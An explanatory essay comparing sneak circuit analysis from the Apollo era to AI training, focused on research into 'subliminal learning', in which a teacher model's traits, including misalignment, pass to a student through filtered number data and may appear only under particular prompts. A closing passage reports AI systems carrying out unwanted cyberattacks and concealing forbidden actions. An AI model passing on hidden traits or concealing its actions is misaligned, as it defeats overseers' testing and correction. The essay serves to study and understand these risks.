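# Sneak circuit analysis as an analogy for unintended AI behavior

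## A rocket engine shutdown with no broken part

A sneak circuit is an unexpected path or flow of logic in a system's design that can cause an unwanted function or block a wanted one, even when every component works. The term comes from electrical engineering, and engineers have since applied the idea to software and operating procedures. In the late 1960s, Boeing developed sneak circuit analysis, a systematic search for such paths, for NASA's Apollo program.

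NASA supplied the first example, a small launch circuit that appears as the "original" sneak circuit in Boeing's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Handbook* (1970). Its main parts are two relay coils. A relay is a switch with a coil of wire that becomes a magnet when a small current runs through it, and the magnet moves a contact. Current through one coil turns the rocket engine on, and current through the other turns it off. On the pad, two detachable connections, the tail plug and the fly-away umbilical, link the rocket to ground equipment. Both come out as the rocket rises.

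The engine-on coil and the engine-off coil meet at a shared point inside the rocket. The tail plug connects that point to electrical ground, the common return for current. In normal use, the engine-on current passes through its own coil, reaches the shared point and leaves by the tail plug. The other end of the engine-off coil runs out through the fly-away umbilical to a launch-abort switch. If someone sets that switch to ABORT, current comes in through the umbilical, crosses the engine-off coil to the shared point and leaves by the tail plug, and the engine stops. At rest, the switch connects the umbilical line to ground so that stray voltage on the line cannot stop the engine. Boeing's drawing labels this connection "safety ground."

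Suppose now that the tail plug comes out a moment before the umbilical. The engine-on current still reaches the shared point, but its usual path to ground is gone. The only remaining path runs backward through the engine-off coil, out through the umbilical, across the resting abort switch and into the safety ground, which the designers added to prevent an accidental shutdown. A simple relay coil becomes a magnet whichever way the current flows, so the engine-off relay operates and the engine shuts down just after the vehicle has left the pad.

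### Mercury-Redstone 1

Boeing drew this circuit for a "typical" missile or launch vehicle, without naming one. It is very probably a simplified picture of Mercury-Redstone 1, an uncrewed test in November 1960 of the rocket and capsule that would later carry the first American into space. This is an inference from the mechanism, which is almost identical. The history also fits, since NASA's first investigations of this sort, in the 1960s, concerned the electrical controls for launching missiles, according to Naval Sea Systems Command's *Contracting and Management Guide for Sneak Circuit Analysis (SCA)* (1980).

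NASA's *MR-1*, a chapter of the agency's history of Project Mercury, gives the fullest account of the day. The engine lit on schedule at 9 a.m. on November 21. Engineers watching by periscope from the blockhouse heard the roar stop abruptly and saw the rocket, which had risen four or five inches at most, wobble and settle back on its fins. Then the escape tower, a small rocket on top of the capsule meant to pull it clear in an emergency, fired and left without the capsule. It climbed 4,000 feet and came down about 400 yards away. Three seconds after the tower left, the capsule's parachutes began to come out of the top and flutter down beside the rocket.

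The rocket was now a danger on the pad. Its tail fins were damaged and its shell was wrinkled. Its self-destruct system would stay live until the battery ran down the next morning. The main parachute still hung from the capsule, and a strong wind might have filled it and pulled the rocket and capsule over.

Two days later George Low, an official at NASA headquarters, passed on an explanation from engineers at the launch site. A plug at the rocket's tail had two prongs, one designed to come out about half an inch before the other. On this launch the second prong came out 21 milliseconds after the first. If the rocket had no ground connection during that interval, current could close a relay that gave the normal engine-cutoff signal, and 21 milliseconds was apparently just long enough. The rocket's designers in Huntsville had not yet confirmed this when Low wrote. Cassidy, Johnson and colleagues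 (1964), in a later technical history of the project, put the interval at 29 milliseconds, which is probably the better figure, and described two separate connectors instead of one plug with two prongs. NASA's *Mercury-Redstone Launch Vehicle* also describes power and control connectors that separated too early. The accounts agree that connections to the ground separated in a sequence that let current flow through the cutoff relay.

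Redstone missiles had been flying since 1953 without this happening, and Low's memo contains a plausible reason. The military missile was lighter than the Mercury version, which had a longer propellant tank, so it would have left the pad faster. Its prongs would then have separated closer together in time, leaving the relay too little time to close. The path was already in the circuit, and a change elsewhere in the vehicle gave the relay the few extra milliseconds it needed. Pre-launch checks could not have exposed the path because the rocket was always connected to ground during them, and the problem occurred only without that connection.

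Low named no part that had broken or fallen short of its specification, meaning the statement of what a part must do. The plug separated at liftoff and the relay closed when current passed through its coil, as each was supposed to. Even the odd business with the escape tower was correct behavior of a kind. The capsule had received a normal cutoff signal, the one that marks the end of powered flight, and at that point in a real flight the tower is dead weight. Its equipment therefore went through the normal sequence instead of an emergency escape. (Project engineers were glad that the sequence had run perfectly, and unhappy that the capsule had not aborted.)

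There is some doubt about the plugs, because a cable or connector that a crew had set slightly too long would also delay a separation. That would be a mistake in preparing the rocket, outside what the designers had planned. But no part would have been broken, and the drawings would still have contained the circuit that could turn a delay of a few hundredths of a second into an engine shutdown.

The repairs were changes to the design, which also suggests that no part had broken. Engineers added a ground cable long enough to keep the rocket grounded until every other plug was out. They also altered the circuitry so that no cutoff signal could reach the capsule during the first 130 seconds of thrust. Normal cutoff came at 140 seconds. NASA put the same capsule, with a replacement escape tower, on another Redstone and flew it successfully on December 19, 1960.

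### The four kinds

Boeing's engineers began the Apollo work without an accurate definition of a sneak circuit. The definition they arrived at covers the people around the electrical hardware as well as the hardware itself, since what an operator sees on a panel and then does can be part of a sneak circuit. Boeing therefore sorted sneak circuits into four kinds, only one of which involves current flowing along an unintended path.

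A sneak path is an unexpected route along which current or energy can flow. Miller (1989), in *Sneak Circuit Analysis for the Common Man*, describes one in an aircraft cargo door circuit. The normal door switch draws power through a contact that closes only when the landing gear is down, to keep the door from opening in flight. An emergency switch bypasses that contact. If both switches are closed in flight, current runs backward through the normal switch into the landing-gear circuit and lowers the wheels. Miller's fix is to put a diode, which passes current in only one direction, in line with the normal switch.

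Sneak timing means that something happens, or fails to happen, at an unexpected moment. In one of Boeing's examples, several independent controls act on a single motor-driven switch. In certain positions they send it opposing commands, so it cycles back and forth endlessly. The launch circuit is also partly a case of sneak timing, because its reverse path exists only if the connections separate in the wrong order.

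A sneak indication is a false or ambiguous display. In Boeing's example, a lamp wired to two valves lights when either valve is closed. An operator who takes the light to mean that both are closed may act on a false belief, even though the lamp, wiring and valves all work.

A sneak label causes harm by misleading the operator. Boeing described two circuit breakers labeled for particular equipment in a system, even though either breaker could power all of it. An operator who opened the breaker labeled for the heaters, expecting to turn them off, could leave them running on current from the other breaker.

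The Navy adopted Boeing's four kinds in 1980, and they appear almost unchanged in NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electromechanical Systems* (1995). Other organizations have adjusted the list, and British defense engineers count "sneak opens" as a fifth kind in hardware.

### Why testing does not find them

The Navy guide begins its explanation with two wiring arrangements in a car, each reasonable on its own. In the first, the ignition switch powers a line shared by the radio and the brake lights, and the brake pedal operates a switch between that line and the lights. In the second, the hazard flasher powers the same lights directly from the battery, because hazard lights have to work in a parked car.

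If the driver turns the ignition off, leaves the radio switched on, switches on the hazard lights and presses the brake, the radio turns on and off in time with the brake lights. Pulses of current from the flasher reach the brake lights, as they should. But the pedal has closed the switch between the lights and the ignition line, so the pulses also travel backward through that switch, into the ignition line and on to the radio.

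Four switches with two positions each have 16 possible settings, and exactly one of them produces the pulsing radio. A tester could try them all in a few minutes, but an ordinary test plan would only check that the radio plays with the ignition on, that the brake lights respond to the pedal and that the hazard lights flash. The car would pass every time. Naval Sea Systems Command observed that most test programs are meant to determine whether the desired functions occur under given conditions. Such programs can miss a sneak circuit, which is an undesired function under conditions that nobody thought to list.

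Testing every combination of switch settings soon becomes impractical. Each added switch doubles the number of combinations, so thirty switches have 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. Testing one per second without stopping would take about 34 years. That count also leaves out order, which was what mattered on the launch pad. Ten plugs can come out in 3,628,800 different sequences, even before accounting for the milliseconds between them. Testing a liftoff can also use up the rocket. Boeing instead searched the drawings for suspicious connections, which does not require setting any switches.

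### A failed part and a defective design

Most safety analysis asks what happens when a part fails. In a failure modes and effects analysis, for instance, an engineer goes through the parts of a system and asks what would happen if each one stuck, snapped or burned out. This work is useful, and sneak circuit analysis does not replace it. But an engineer who studies only the cutoff relay's failures has no reason to examine what happens when it works. According to *Sneak Circuit Analysis*, from the British Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, such methods will not necessarily find sneaks, because sneaks do not result from failure.

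A component fails when it stops doing what its specification requires. A design defect is a flaw in how the parts are connected or in what the designers required of them. One way to tell them apart is to imagine replacing every component with a perfect new copy. This would fix a problem caused by a burned-out relay. But if the cause was a path like the one in the launch circuit, the new rocket would still shut down whenever the plugs separated in the same order, because its parts would be connected in the same way.

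When engineers describe a sneak circuit as a malfunction without faults, they mean only that no part failed. The design may still be flawed, as it was in the rocket that switched itself off four inches above the pad, and someone may still have made a mistake. The Navy guide lists three main sources of sneak conditions: the complexity of the system, changes to it, and the way people operate it. Complexity matters partly because large systems have many design groups and suppliers, each of which may understand its own piece thoroughly but know little about the piece next to it. A change may be correct in itself and still undo an assumption that someone made elsewhere years before. If Low's explanation was right, the heavier Mercury-Redstone was a change of that sort.

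### The comparison with AI

An AI system can also do something nobody intended while each of its parts works as designed. The resemblance to a sneak circuit is worth testing in the process that produces a model and in groups of models that work together.

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large calculation. A computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers, the model's weights, and uses the result to pick the next word or fragment of a word. It then repeats the process for the one after that. The weights determine how the model responds.

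Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand, starting from more or less random values. The computer runs the model on a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a vast number of these corrections, the model predicts text well, and its weights hold whatever patterns helped it do so. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A company might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand good replies to customers to make its answers sound more like them.

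An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as email, files and program commands. The model itself only produces output. Ordinary software reads that output, carries out the requested action, and returns the result to the model as new text. An agent asked to arrange a meeting might read a calendar, write to three people and book a room, without anyone approving the steps in between. The permissions granted by its users and their organization determine what it can reach.

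## How Boeing searched Apollo for sneak circuits, and what the method misses

If the comparison with AI holds, some of what engineers know about finding sneak circuits may apply to AI. In Boeing's method, an analyst redraws a circuit with most of the detail left out so that its overall shape is easy to see, then looks for shapes that have caused trouble before.

NASA officials in Houston started the Apollo work in early 1968, after recognizing that a sneak circuit could destroy critical equipment or endanger a crew. Boeing's team included electrical and electronic analysts and data-processing specialists. They had no theory to start from, so they studied the sneak circuits they knew about and based their method on arrangements that often led to trouble, such as switch settings that joined two power sources.

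### From wiring data to network trees

The first step is to establish exactly what connects to what. Engineers usually work from system schematics, which show a whole function from power to ground. But people draw these by hand from more detailed documents, and they may replace a real circuit with a simplified equivalent or leave out a wire that could be the sneak path. Boeing's team therefore preferred the documents that the factories worked from: the detailed schematic of each electronic box, and the wire lists, which give both ends of every wire in the cables between boxes.

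This produced far more paper than an engineer could comfortably follow, so Boeing wrote a computer program to do the tracing. The program stored each piece of wiring as a pair of endpoints and joined pairs that shared an endpoint until it had complete paths through the spacecraft. It also listed wires that led nowhere. The team found many errors in the schematics as well. Any later change to the wiring could invalidate finished work, so the analysts had to stay in close touch with the people who controlled changes.

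Next, the analysts divide the system into manageable pieces. Boeing used four levels, from the main power sources through two layers of power and control circuits to the signals that drive displays and recorders. Every level can contain switches, so the analysts search all four. The team left out logic circuits that run in step with timing pulses, like those in a computer.

For each piece, the analyst draws a network tree, a simplified drawing of every possible connection with power at the top and ground at the bottom. The analyst leaves out part names, wire numbers and physical locations but keeps switch labels, since a misleading label can itself be the problem. A circuit spread over many pages of drawings then fits on one small sheet.

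The analyst first draws every switch closed in all its positions at once, even positions that exclude each other, such as "normal" and "emergency." No real circuit could be in that state, but the drawing contains every path that any real state could produce. The analyst later opens switches selectively to discard the impossible paths. Plugs that disconnect in normal operation also count as switches. This matters for the launch circuit because an engineer could easily mistake the tail plug on an ordinary schematic for a permanent connection to ground.

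### The launch circuit as an H

The analyst then examines each node, a point where branches of the tree meet, and reduces the circuit around it to a basic pattern. In the power dome pattern, separate branches lead up from the node to more than one power source. In a ground dome, separate branches lead down to more than one ground point. In an H, a crossbar joins two nodes, each with its own branches to power and ground. Current can flow through the crossbar in either direction, depending on which switches are open.

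The launch circuit is shaped like an H. The left side runs from power through the engine-on coil to the shared point in the rocket, then through the tail plug to ground. The right side is the abort switch, which connects to power in its ABORT position and to the safety ground in its resting position. The crossbar contains the engine-off coil in series with the umbilical. When the engine-on command is present and the umbilical is still connected, the tail plug and abort switch have four possible combinations.

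| Tail plug | Abort switch | Current through the engine-off coil | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | At rest | None | Engine runs |
| Connected | ABORT | Toward the shared point | Engine stops, as intended |
| Out | At rest | Away from the shared point | Engine stops, unintended |
| Out | ABORT | None | Engine-off relay ignores the command |

Boeing pointed out only the unintended shutdown. The ineffective abort command follows from the same drawing if both power supplies have the same voltage, because each end of the coil is then at that voltage and the circuit has no path left to ground. (The engine might stop anyway, because the engine-on coil has also lost its current.) So one H can contain both an unwanted function and a blocked one. An analyst who knew little about rockets would still have reason to examine this H, because its crossbar holds a relay coil that responds to current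 in either direction.

### Clues, and links between trees

Analysts look for clues, which are patterns of connections or labels that earlier sneak circuits had in common. Boeing's 1970 list had seven types. One concerns paths between power sources. If a tree can connect a 28-volt source to a 14-volt source, the voltage difference will drive current from the first into the second. Another concerns points that designers treat as ground. Two such points may differ in voltage because the structure between them has some resistance, and equipment connected there may then receive less than its full voltage. The remaining types cover reversed current, conflicting controls, relay timing, ambiguous indicators and misleading labels.

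Later analysts phrased clues as questions. *Sneak analysis* (1997), a standard from the European space standards body ECSS, includes questions about whether a device can be off when the source that should power it is on, and whether a current path can exist briefly while a switch is changing position. ECSS also changed the search by having the analyst identify the parts that could cause harm if they operated when they shouldn't or failed to operate, and trace the paths between those parts and their sources.

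According to NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline* (1995), the H pattern alone had more than 60 clues, and almost half of critical sneak circuits involved it. Contractors often treated their lists of clues as trade secrets, which made it hard for customers to judge how good a list was. ECSS published a basic list as the second part of its standard.

The analyst applies the clues at every node, for each way the crew might operate the equipment. Boeing suggested making three copies of the tree, for normal, backup and emergency operation, and marking the live paths on each. It told analysts, in capital letters, not to attempt every combination of switch settings. This was unnecessary because the tree already showed all the paths and the clues narrowed the settings to the few worth working through. The method can therefore handle thirty switches and their billion combinations, but it can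 miss a harmful combination that matches no clue.

Finally, Boeing searched for links between trees. A relay's coil may be in one tree and its contact in another, with no wire between them, yet current in the first tree changes the connections in the second. Boeing drew each link as an extra branch and looked for the same patterns in the combined drawing. Such links can produce a relay race, in which the outcome depends on which relay moves first. Boeing found that connections between subsystems were the most common source of sneak circuits.

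### Apollo, Skylab and software

By July 1970, Boeing had found more than 60 sneak circuits in Apollo, and changes in crew procedure could keep most of them from being triggered. The engineers on Mercury-Redstone had changed the wiring instead. A new instruction costs much less than rewiring a spacecraft, but it leaves the path in place and relies on the crew to follow the instruction every time.

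NASA also ordered an analysis of Skylab, the space station it launched in 1973. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1993) reports that the analysis found 44 sneak circuits and a number of unnecessary components. These totals show that the method found real flaws in equipment that capable engineers had already reviewed, but not how dangerous the flaws were or how many remained.

Boeing called the analysis "expensive, but worthwhile," reasoning that one sneak circuit could cost more than the whole search. That is plausible for a crewed spacecraft, but Boeing was not a neutral judge, and it was soon looking for customers elsewhere. *Sneak circuit analysis of instrumentation and control systems* (Rankin and Williams, 1974), presented at a technology-transfer conference in Houston, described the method as particularly suitable for industrial controls.

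Engineers also extended the method to software. A program's flow diagram shows the order in which a computer can carry out instructions, branching where the next step depends on a condition. They noticed that the diagrams of programs with known sneak paths tended to share certain shapes, much as the circuits had. They compiled new clues from those shapes and adapted their electrical path-finding programs to trace paths through instructions. The flaws they looked for included loops that never resolve, code that no path can reach, and unused ways into or out of a subroutine. Naval Sea Systems Command reported in 1980 that this analysis cost about $10 per instruction of assembly code, the low-level language in which programmers wrote much of the software for such equipment. A person working by hand could analyze programs of perhaps 300 to 500 statements, and fewer if the code was badly organized.

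Sneak analysis of software became harder to justify as programming practice improved. The Navy already expected projects to need it less if they used modern coding methods, good compilers and independent checking, but still considered it useful for software that directly controlled hardware. By 1997, ECSS advised against applying sneak analysis to software alone if a project already required inspections and the usual static and dynamic analyses of the code.

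Digital hardware can be in too many states for an analyst to think through one at a time, so engineers added computer simulation. ECSS considered the method best suited to electrical systems made of separate components, with relatively few integrated circuits. It also said the search is unlikely to find anything significant in a system so complicated that the analyst has to draw its main parts as black boxes, since any path inside a box is missing from the drawing.

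### Failure analysis, fault trees and testing

Reliability engineers already had several methods for finding problems, each based on a different assumption. Failure modes and effects analysis starts by assuming that a part has failed and traces the effects. Engineers use the results to plan maintenance and choose which spares to stock. The method does not normally cover unsuitable commands from an operator, and Naval Sea Systems Command thought sneak circuit analysis could fill that gap.

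A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from a harmful event back to the combinations of failures and human errors that could cause it. For the launch circuit, the event might be "engine stops just after liftoff," and the causes might include a stuck relay, a broken wire and someone setting the abort switch. The analyst could also add "current enters the engine-off coil from the wrong side," but would have to think of it, because no step in the method would reveal it. Analysts also don't build trees for events that nobody recognizes as hazards, whereas sneak circuit analysis counts any departure from the design's intent, including ones that look harmless.

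Another difference, according to the Navy, is that analysts building fault trees include remote possibilities, while those looking for sneak circuits concentrate on arrangements that have gone wrong before. This makes the sneak search efficient, but it can miss new kinds of sneak circuit because they have not gone wrong before.

Testing has an advantage over all three because the engineer watches the actual equipment, including whatever the drawings leave out. But the engineer must still choose the right conditions, as with the pulsing car radio. Test equipment can also introduce sneak circuits, so the Navy recommended analyzing its connection to the unit under test. The Navy also thought analysis could improve testing, since an analyst who suspects a path can tell the testers which settings to try.

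Sneak circuit analysts assume that every component works and that the documents describe the equipment correctly. They may notice by chance a part whose failure would disable the system, but they do not search for such parts systematically. Both they and the engineers doing the failure analysis could therefore miss a path that opens only after some part has failed. The Navy saw that a project could share work between analyses by using the same network trees for several of them.

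### What the method misses

The Navy's 1980 guide for officials deciding whether to buy the analysis openly describes the method's weaknesses. The most basic is that it depends on people. A computer can trace paths and flag suspicious patterns, but someone who understands the system in detail has to decide whether each pattern could do harm in practice, and will miss some. In 1980 there was no approved government procedure, so contractors also differed in their training, their software and the quality of their clues.

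Drawings also leave out some physical effects. Two conductors close together can store a little electric charge between them, as a small capacitor would. In a transistor amplifier, this stray capacitance can feed part of the output back to the input and make the circuit oscillate. Engineers commonly call this a sneak circuit too. An analyst working from drawings would not normally find it, however carefully they searched, because the drawings show no capacitor there.

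Analysts also cannot tell when the search is complete. Naval Sea Systems Command considered it "virtually impossible" to determine whether an analysis had found all or nearly all of a system's sneak circuits, and added that other kinds of analysis have a similar problem. Yet in the same guide, it told officials to require enough data from contractors to provide assurance that they had identified every potential sneak condition. Boeing went further in 1970 and included certifying the analyzed circuits as free of sneaks among its final steps. An analyst can reasonably certify that a team examined every node using a particular list of clues, but this does not guarantee that no sneak circuit remains.

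Cost also limits the search. The Navy's estimates, in 1979 dollars, ranged from $29 for a resistor to $468 for a large integrated circuit, with relays and switches at $79 each. These figures covered only the analysis of each part. A sample system with 900 listed parts came to $103,800. Manual analysis was practical only up to about 100 or 200 parts, and the British Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems also described computers as essential for all but very simple systems.

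Buyers could save money by analyzing only the most critical subsystems, or only the connections between subsystems, but they risked missing a sneak path inside a part they left out. In 1995, NASA recommended using the method only where the potential for a hazard was high. Timing also affects the cost. If analysts start early, the design may change before they finish, and if they start late, the hardware may already contain the flaw. Boeing advised starting as soon as the design details were complete and using a team independent of the designers.

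### A place in the standards

The method has had modest standing among risk specialists. The first edition of IEC 31010, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on risk assessment techniques, listed sneak circuit analysis as one of 31 techniques (IEC, 2009). It rated the method "applicable" to identifying risks, one grade below failure modes and effects analysis, and "not applicable" to judging how likely or how serious they are. The second edition, IEC's *Risk management* (2019), does not list the method.

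The absence of sneak circuit analysis is weak evidence that engineers have rejected it. IEC had stated in the scope of *Risk management* (2009) that leaving a technique out did not make it invalid. Aerospace organizations have continued to publish documents specifically on the method. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics published a standard, *Performance-Based Sneak Circuit Analysis (SCA) Requirements* (2009). In Europe, ECSS replaced its sneak analysis standards with technical memoranda, which it reconfirmed in December 2022.

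## A trait passed between AI models through harmless-looking data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the closest match to a sneak circuit in AI training. One model, the teacher, has a trait such as a fondness for cats and writes sequences of numbers. A filter discards anything that isn't a number. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining numbers and often acquires the same trait. The terms of sneak circuit analysis apply to this effect roughly as follows.

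| Term | On the launch pad | In the training of the student |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A relay, plug or switch | The teacher, the filter or the training program |
| Sneak path | Backward through the engine-off coil | From the teacher's trait, through patterns in its numbers, into the student's weights |
| Triggering input | Plugs separating in the wrong order | A question that brings the trait out, sometimes only after particular opening text |
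| Wiring drawing | The wire lists and schematics | A diagram of the calculation inside the student, or a record of which model wrote data for which |
| Clue | An H with a relay coil in its crossbar | A teacher and student built from the same starting model |

Here, steps in a process count as the components, rather than the student's billions of individual weights. No developer decides what an individual weight should do, so nobody could say whether it was working.

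### Similar ideas in AI safety

AI researchers do not seem to have compared AI behavior to sneak circuits, although some have made the underlying point. *Why failure based thinking is not enough for AI safety*, a personal essay, argues that complex, tightly connected systems can have accidents without any component failing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets aside fault trees and two related methods partly because they trace accidents to the failure of individual components.

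In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for companies trying to build AI that matches people at a wide variety of mental tasks. Sneak circuit analysis is neither among the ten techniques they selected nor in their appendix of techniques they left out. This probably doesn't mean that they considered and rejected it, because they started from the 2019 edition of IEC's risk standard, which does not list the method.

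Koessler and Schuett might have excluded sneak circuit analysis anyway. They left out many techniques that engineers had developed for hardware reliability because they assumed that hardware failures matter much less for catastrophic risks from AI. That would be a poor reason to exclude sneak circuit analysis, in which analysts assume that the hardware works. They did include system-theoretic process analysis, in which analysts reason backward from an undesired event to the ways safety controls might not have their intended effect.

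### From numbers to cats

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) use Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. They give the teacher a love of cats through a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. They then show it a short list of numbers and ask it to continue the sequence with up to ten more, each of at most three digits. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.

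The researchers then train a fresh copy of the model on the remaining requests and replies, without ever giving it the prompt about cats. Afterward they ask it to name its favorite animal, using 50 wordings of the question and sampling 20 answers to each.

The result depends heavily on the training method. A student trained on 25,800 sequences with all its weights free to change named cat 3% of the time. Another student was trained on the same sequences through a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra numbers that leaves the original weights alone and allows only a few directions of change. With the most restrictive adapter possible, this student named cat 87% of the time.

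Feng and colleagues found that several standard restrictions on training, meant to stop fine-tuning from disturbing the rest of a model, made the hidden transfer stronger. The safety ground in the launch circuit backfired in a similar way. The researchers suspect that a preference for cats is a simple change that helps the student match the teacher's numbers, and that restricted training favors simple changes.

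Feng and colleagues got strong transfer without an adapter by using 500,000 sequences. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had argued earlier, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that the effect was a fragile product of adapters (LoRA is the common kind), since it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Adding variety to the sequences mattered more than adding training. Students with large adapters that went through the same 10,000 sequences 40 times picked up less of the preference than students that went through 25,800 sequences twice.

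A dataset can be nearly harmless with one training method and pass on a trait strongly with another. Similarly, the Redstone's circuit seems to have caused no trouble until engineers put it in a heavier vehicle. An inspector who approves a dataset without knowing how someone will train on it is much like an engineer who approved the circuit for the old missile.

Experiments have also ruled out some simpler explanations for the effect. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reproduced it in the same Qwen model and showed that the fine-tuning procedure itself did not cause the preference. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within the teacher's replies, the effect went away, so the presence of certain numbers alone cannot explain it. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in Qwen. They also reported it for a misaligned teacher,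 one inclined to give harmful answers, which is more serious than passing on a preference for cats. *Nature* published a version of their paper in 2026, according to the references in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026).

### Why the starting model matters

A toy model shows how training on one thing can change another. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*. Its score for the number 7 is *a* + *b*, and its score for cats is *b*. The teacher is a copy of this model with *b* raised by 1, which raises both scores by 1. The student starts as an unchanged copy and trains only to match the teacher's score for 7. Both weights affect that score equally, so training raises each by 0.5. The student's score for cats therefore rises by 0.5, although its training never involved cats.

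If a student's cat score were instead *a* − *b*, the same training would raise both weights by 0.5 but leave the score unchanged.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for a teacher that is a copy of the student's starting model, altered by one small training step. If the student takes one sufficiently small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, it will usually move closer to the teacher and cannot move further away.

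Let *d* be the change in the teacher's weights, and let *J* be a table of how much each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*. Training to close that gap moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd*, which equals the squared length of *Jd* and so can't be negative. If the two models started from different weights, *J* would differ between them and the argument would fail.

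The theorem gives the direction of the student's change but not its size, so the student may barely change. It also doesn't quite cover the cat experiment, where the researchers changed the teacher's instructions but not its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a likely connection. It treats the effect of the cat prompt as a push in one direction within the model's internal calculation. In its measurements, training on the cat teacher's numbers pushed the student weakly in the same direction, but more than training on ordinary numbers did.

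*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the role of the starting model slightly differently. The teacher converts its bias into a pattern of numbers more or less arbitrarily, much as a network with random weights would, and only a student with the same internal structure can convert the pattern back. This would also explain why shuffling destroys the signal. Cloud and colleagues concluded that number sequences carry a trait only between models with a shared starting point, but Feng and colleagues have since found weak transfer between models with different starting points.

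### Every step did its job

The teacher in these experiments continued the sequences as requested. The filter let through only numbers in the right format, and the training program made the student better at predicting those numbers. Replacing all three with perfect copies would not stop the student from picking up the trait, because it traveled through slight regularities in the teacher's choice of numbers that none of the steps checked for.

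The researchers planted the trait deliberately, so the experiment demonstrated a path by which a trait could spread, not an accidental case. But developers now use models to write and filter training data for other models and to grade the results. A teacher model used this way could have a trait that nobody had noticed, and someone doing an ordinary inspection of its output might see only numbers.

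Some students also show the trait only under particular conditions. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that described the student as ChatGPT. When they asked the student for its favorite animal under the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers contained "wolf." Under Qwen's usual system prompt, which calls it Qwen, only 0.9% did. A tester who used the usual prompt would have concluded that the student had less interest in wolves than an untrained model, whose figure was 8.9%. The car with the pulsing radio would likewise have passed tests that didn't include the conditions that made the radio pulse.

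In students trained with the usual prompt, the researchers partly located the path. When they switched the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen", they recovered most of the effect. When they switched it off at that word and left it on everywhere else, the effect almost disappeared.

Whether the trait shows up also depends on the prompt. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when given everyday requests, such as writing a short story.

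### The missing drawing

Sneak circuit analysts search a design drawing, but training produces no such drawing of a model. Developers do have something like Boeing's wire lists, since they have every weight and know exactly how the calculation combines them, but almost nothing in the list is labeled. Nearly every number at one stage of the calculation feeds into a great many at the next, so a network tree of the whole model would be a dense mesh with no recognizable shapes.

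Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal calculation produces its behavior, have recovered parts of a drawing of that calculation. One of their main tools is the attribution graph. To make one, they first train a substitute for some of the model's internal stages. The substitute imitates those stages using features, units that ideally each respond to one recognizable thing, such as a word or a topic. Only a small number of features are active at a time. The researchers then run a single prompt. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, they freeze parts of the calculation that would normally vary with the input, including which earlier words the model draws on. Each feature's direct effect on another then becomes a simple multiplication, and the researchers draw the larger effects as lines from the words of the prompt, through the features, to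 the output.

Unlike a network tree, an attribution graph describes a single prompt, as if every switch in the circuit were fixed in place. It can help explain the answer "cat" once someone has found a question and system prompt that produce it, but it doesn't show which other prompts would activate the same path.

Even for one prompt, the graph is incomplete. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports an average replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts for its new method, the best of the four methods it compared. This means that roughly 62% of the influence traced from input to output ran through identified features, and the rest passed through error terms that correct for the substitute's mistakes. ECSS's warning about black boxes applies to those error terms.

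A neat diagram can also be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The trait might also be hard to draw as a single line in a diagram. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* reports a variant of the cat experiment in which students copied randomly chosen parts of the teacher's internal state. Copying 500 numbers transferred nearly all of the preference, while copying only one transferred very little. A signal spread so widely would probably survive the loss of any single connection.

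There is reason to expect better drawings. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to label the graphs, a slow job that people usually do by hand. Its pipeline could support a broad search through many graphs, more like an analyst's search for clues. So far it has been tested on one model and a limited set of tasks.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more optimistic still. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neuron responses examined in one large Qwen model had a single main job, and presented this as a working hypothesis. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, noted both praise and skepticism from other researchers. If the estimate holds up, those main jobs would supply many of the missing labels, but an analyst would still have to find which combinations of correctly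 labeled parts do something unwanted.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately useful problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

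A complete account had proved difficult, and Lindsey also described more pressing needs. Models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Claude and other systems have also carried out unwanted cyberattacks and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and the team has worked hard to find out why. These investigations are more like the inquiry after Mercury-Redstone 1 than Boeing's search of Apollo, because they start with something that has already gone wrong.

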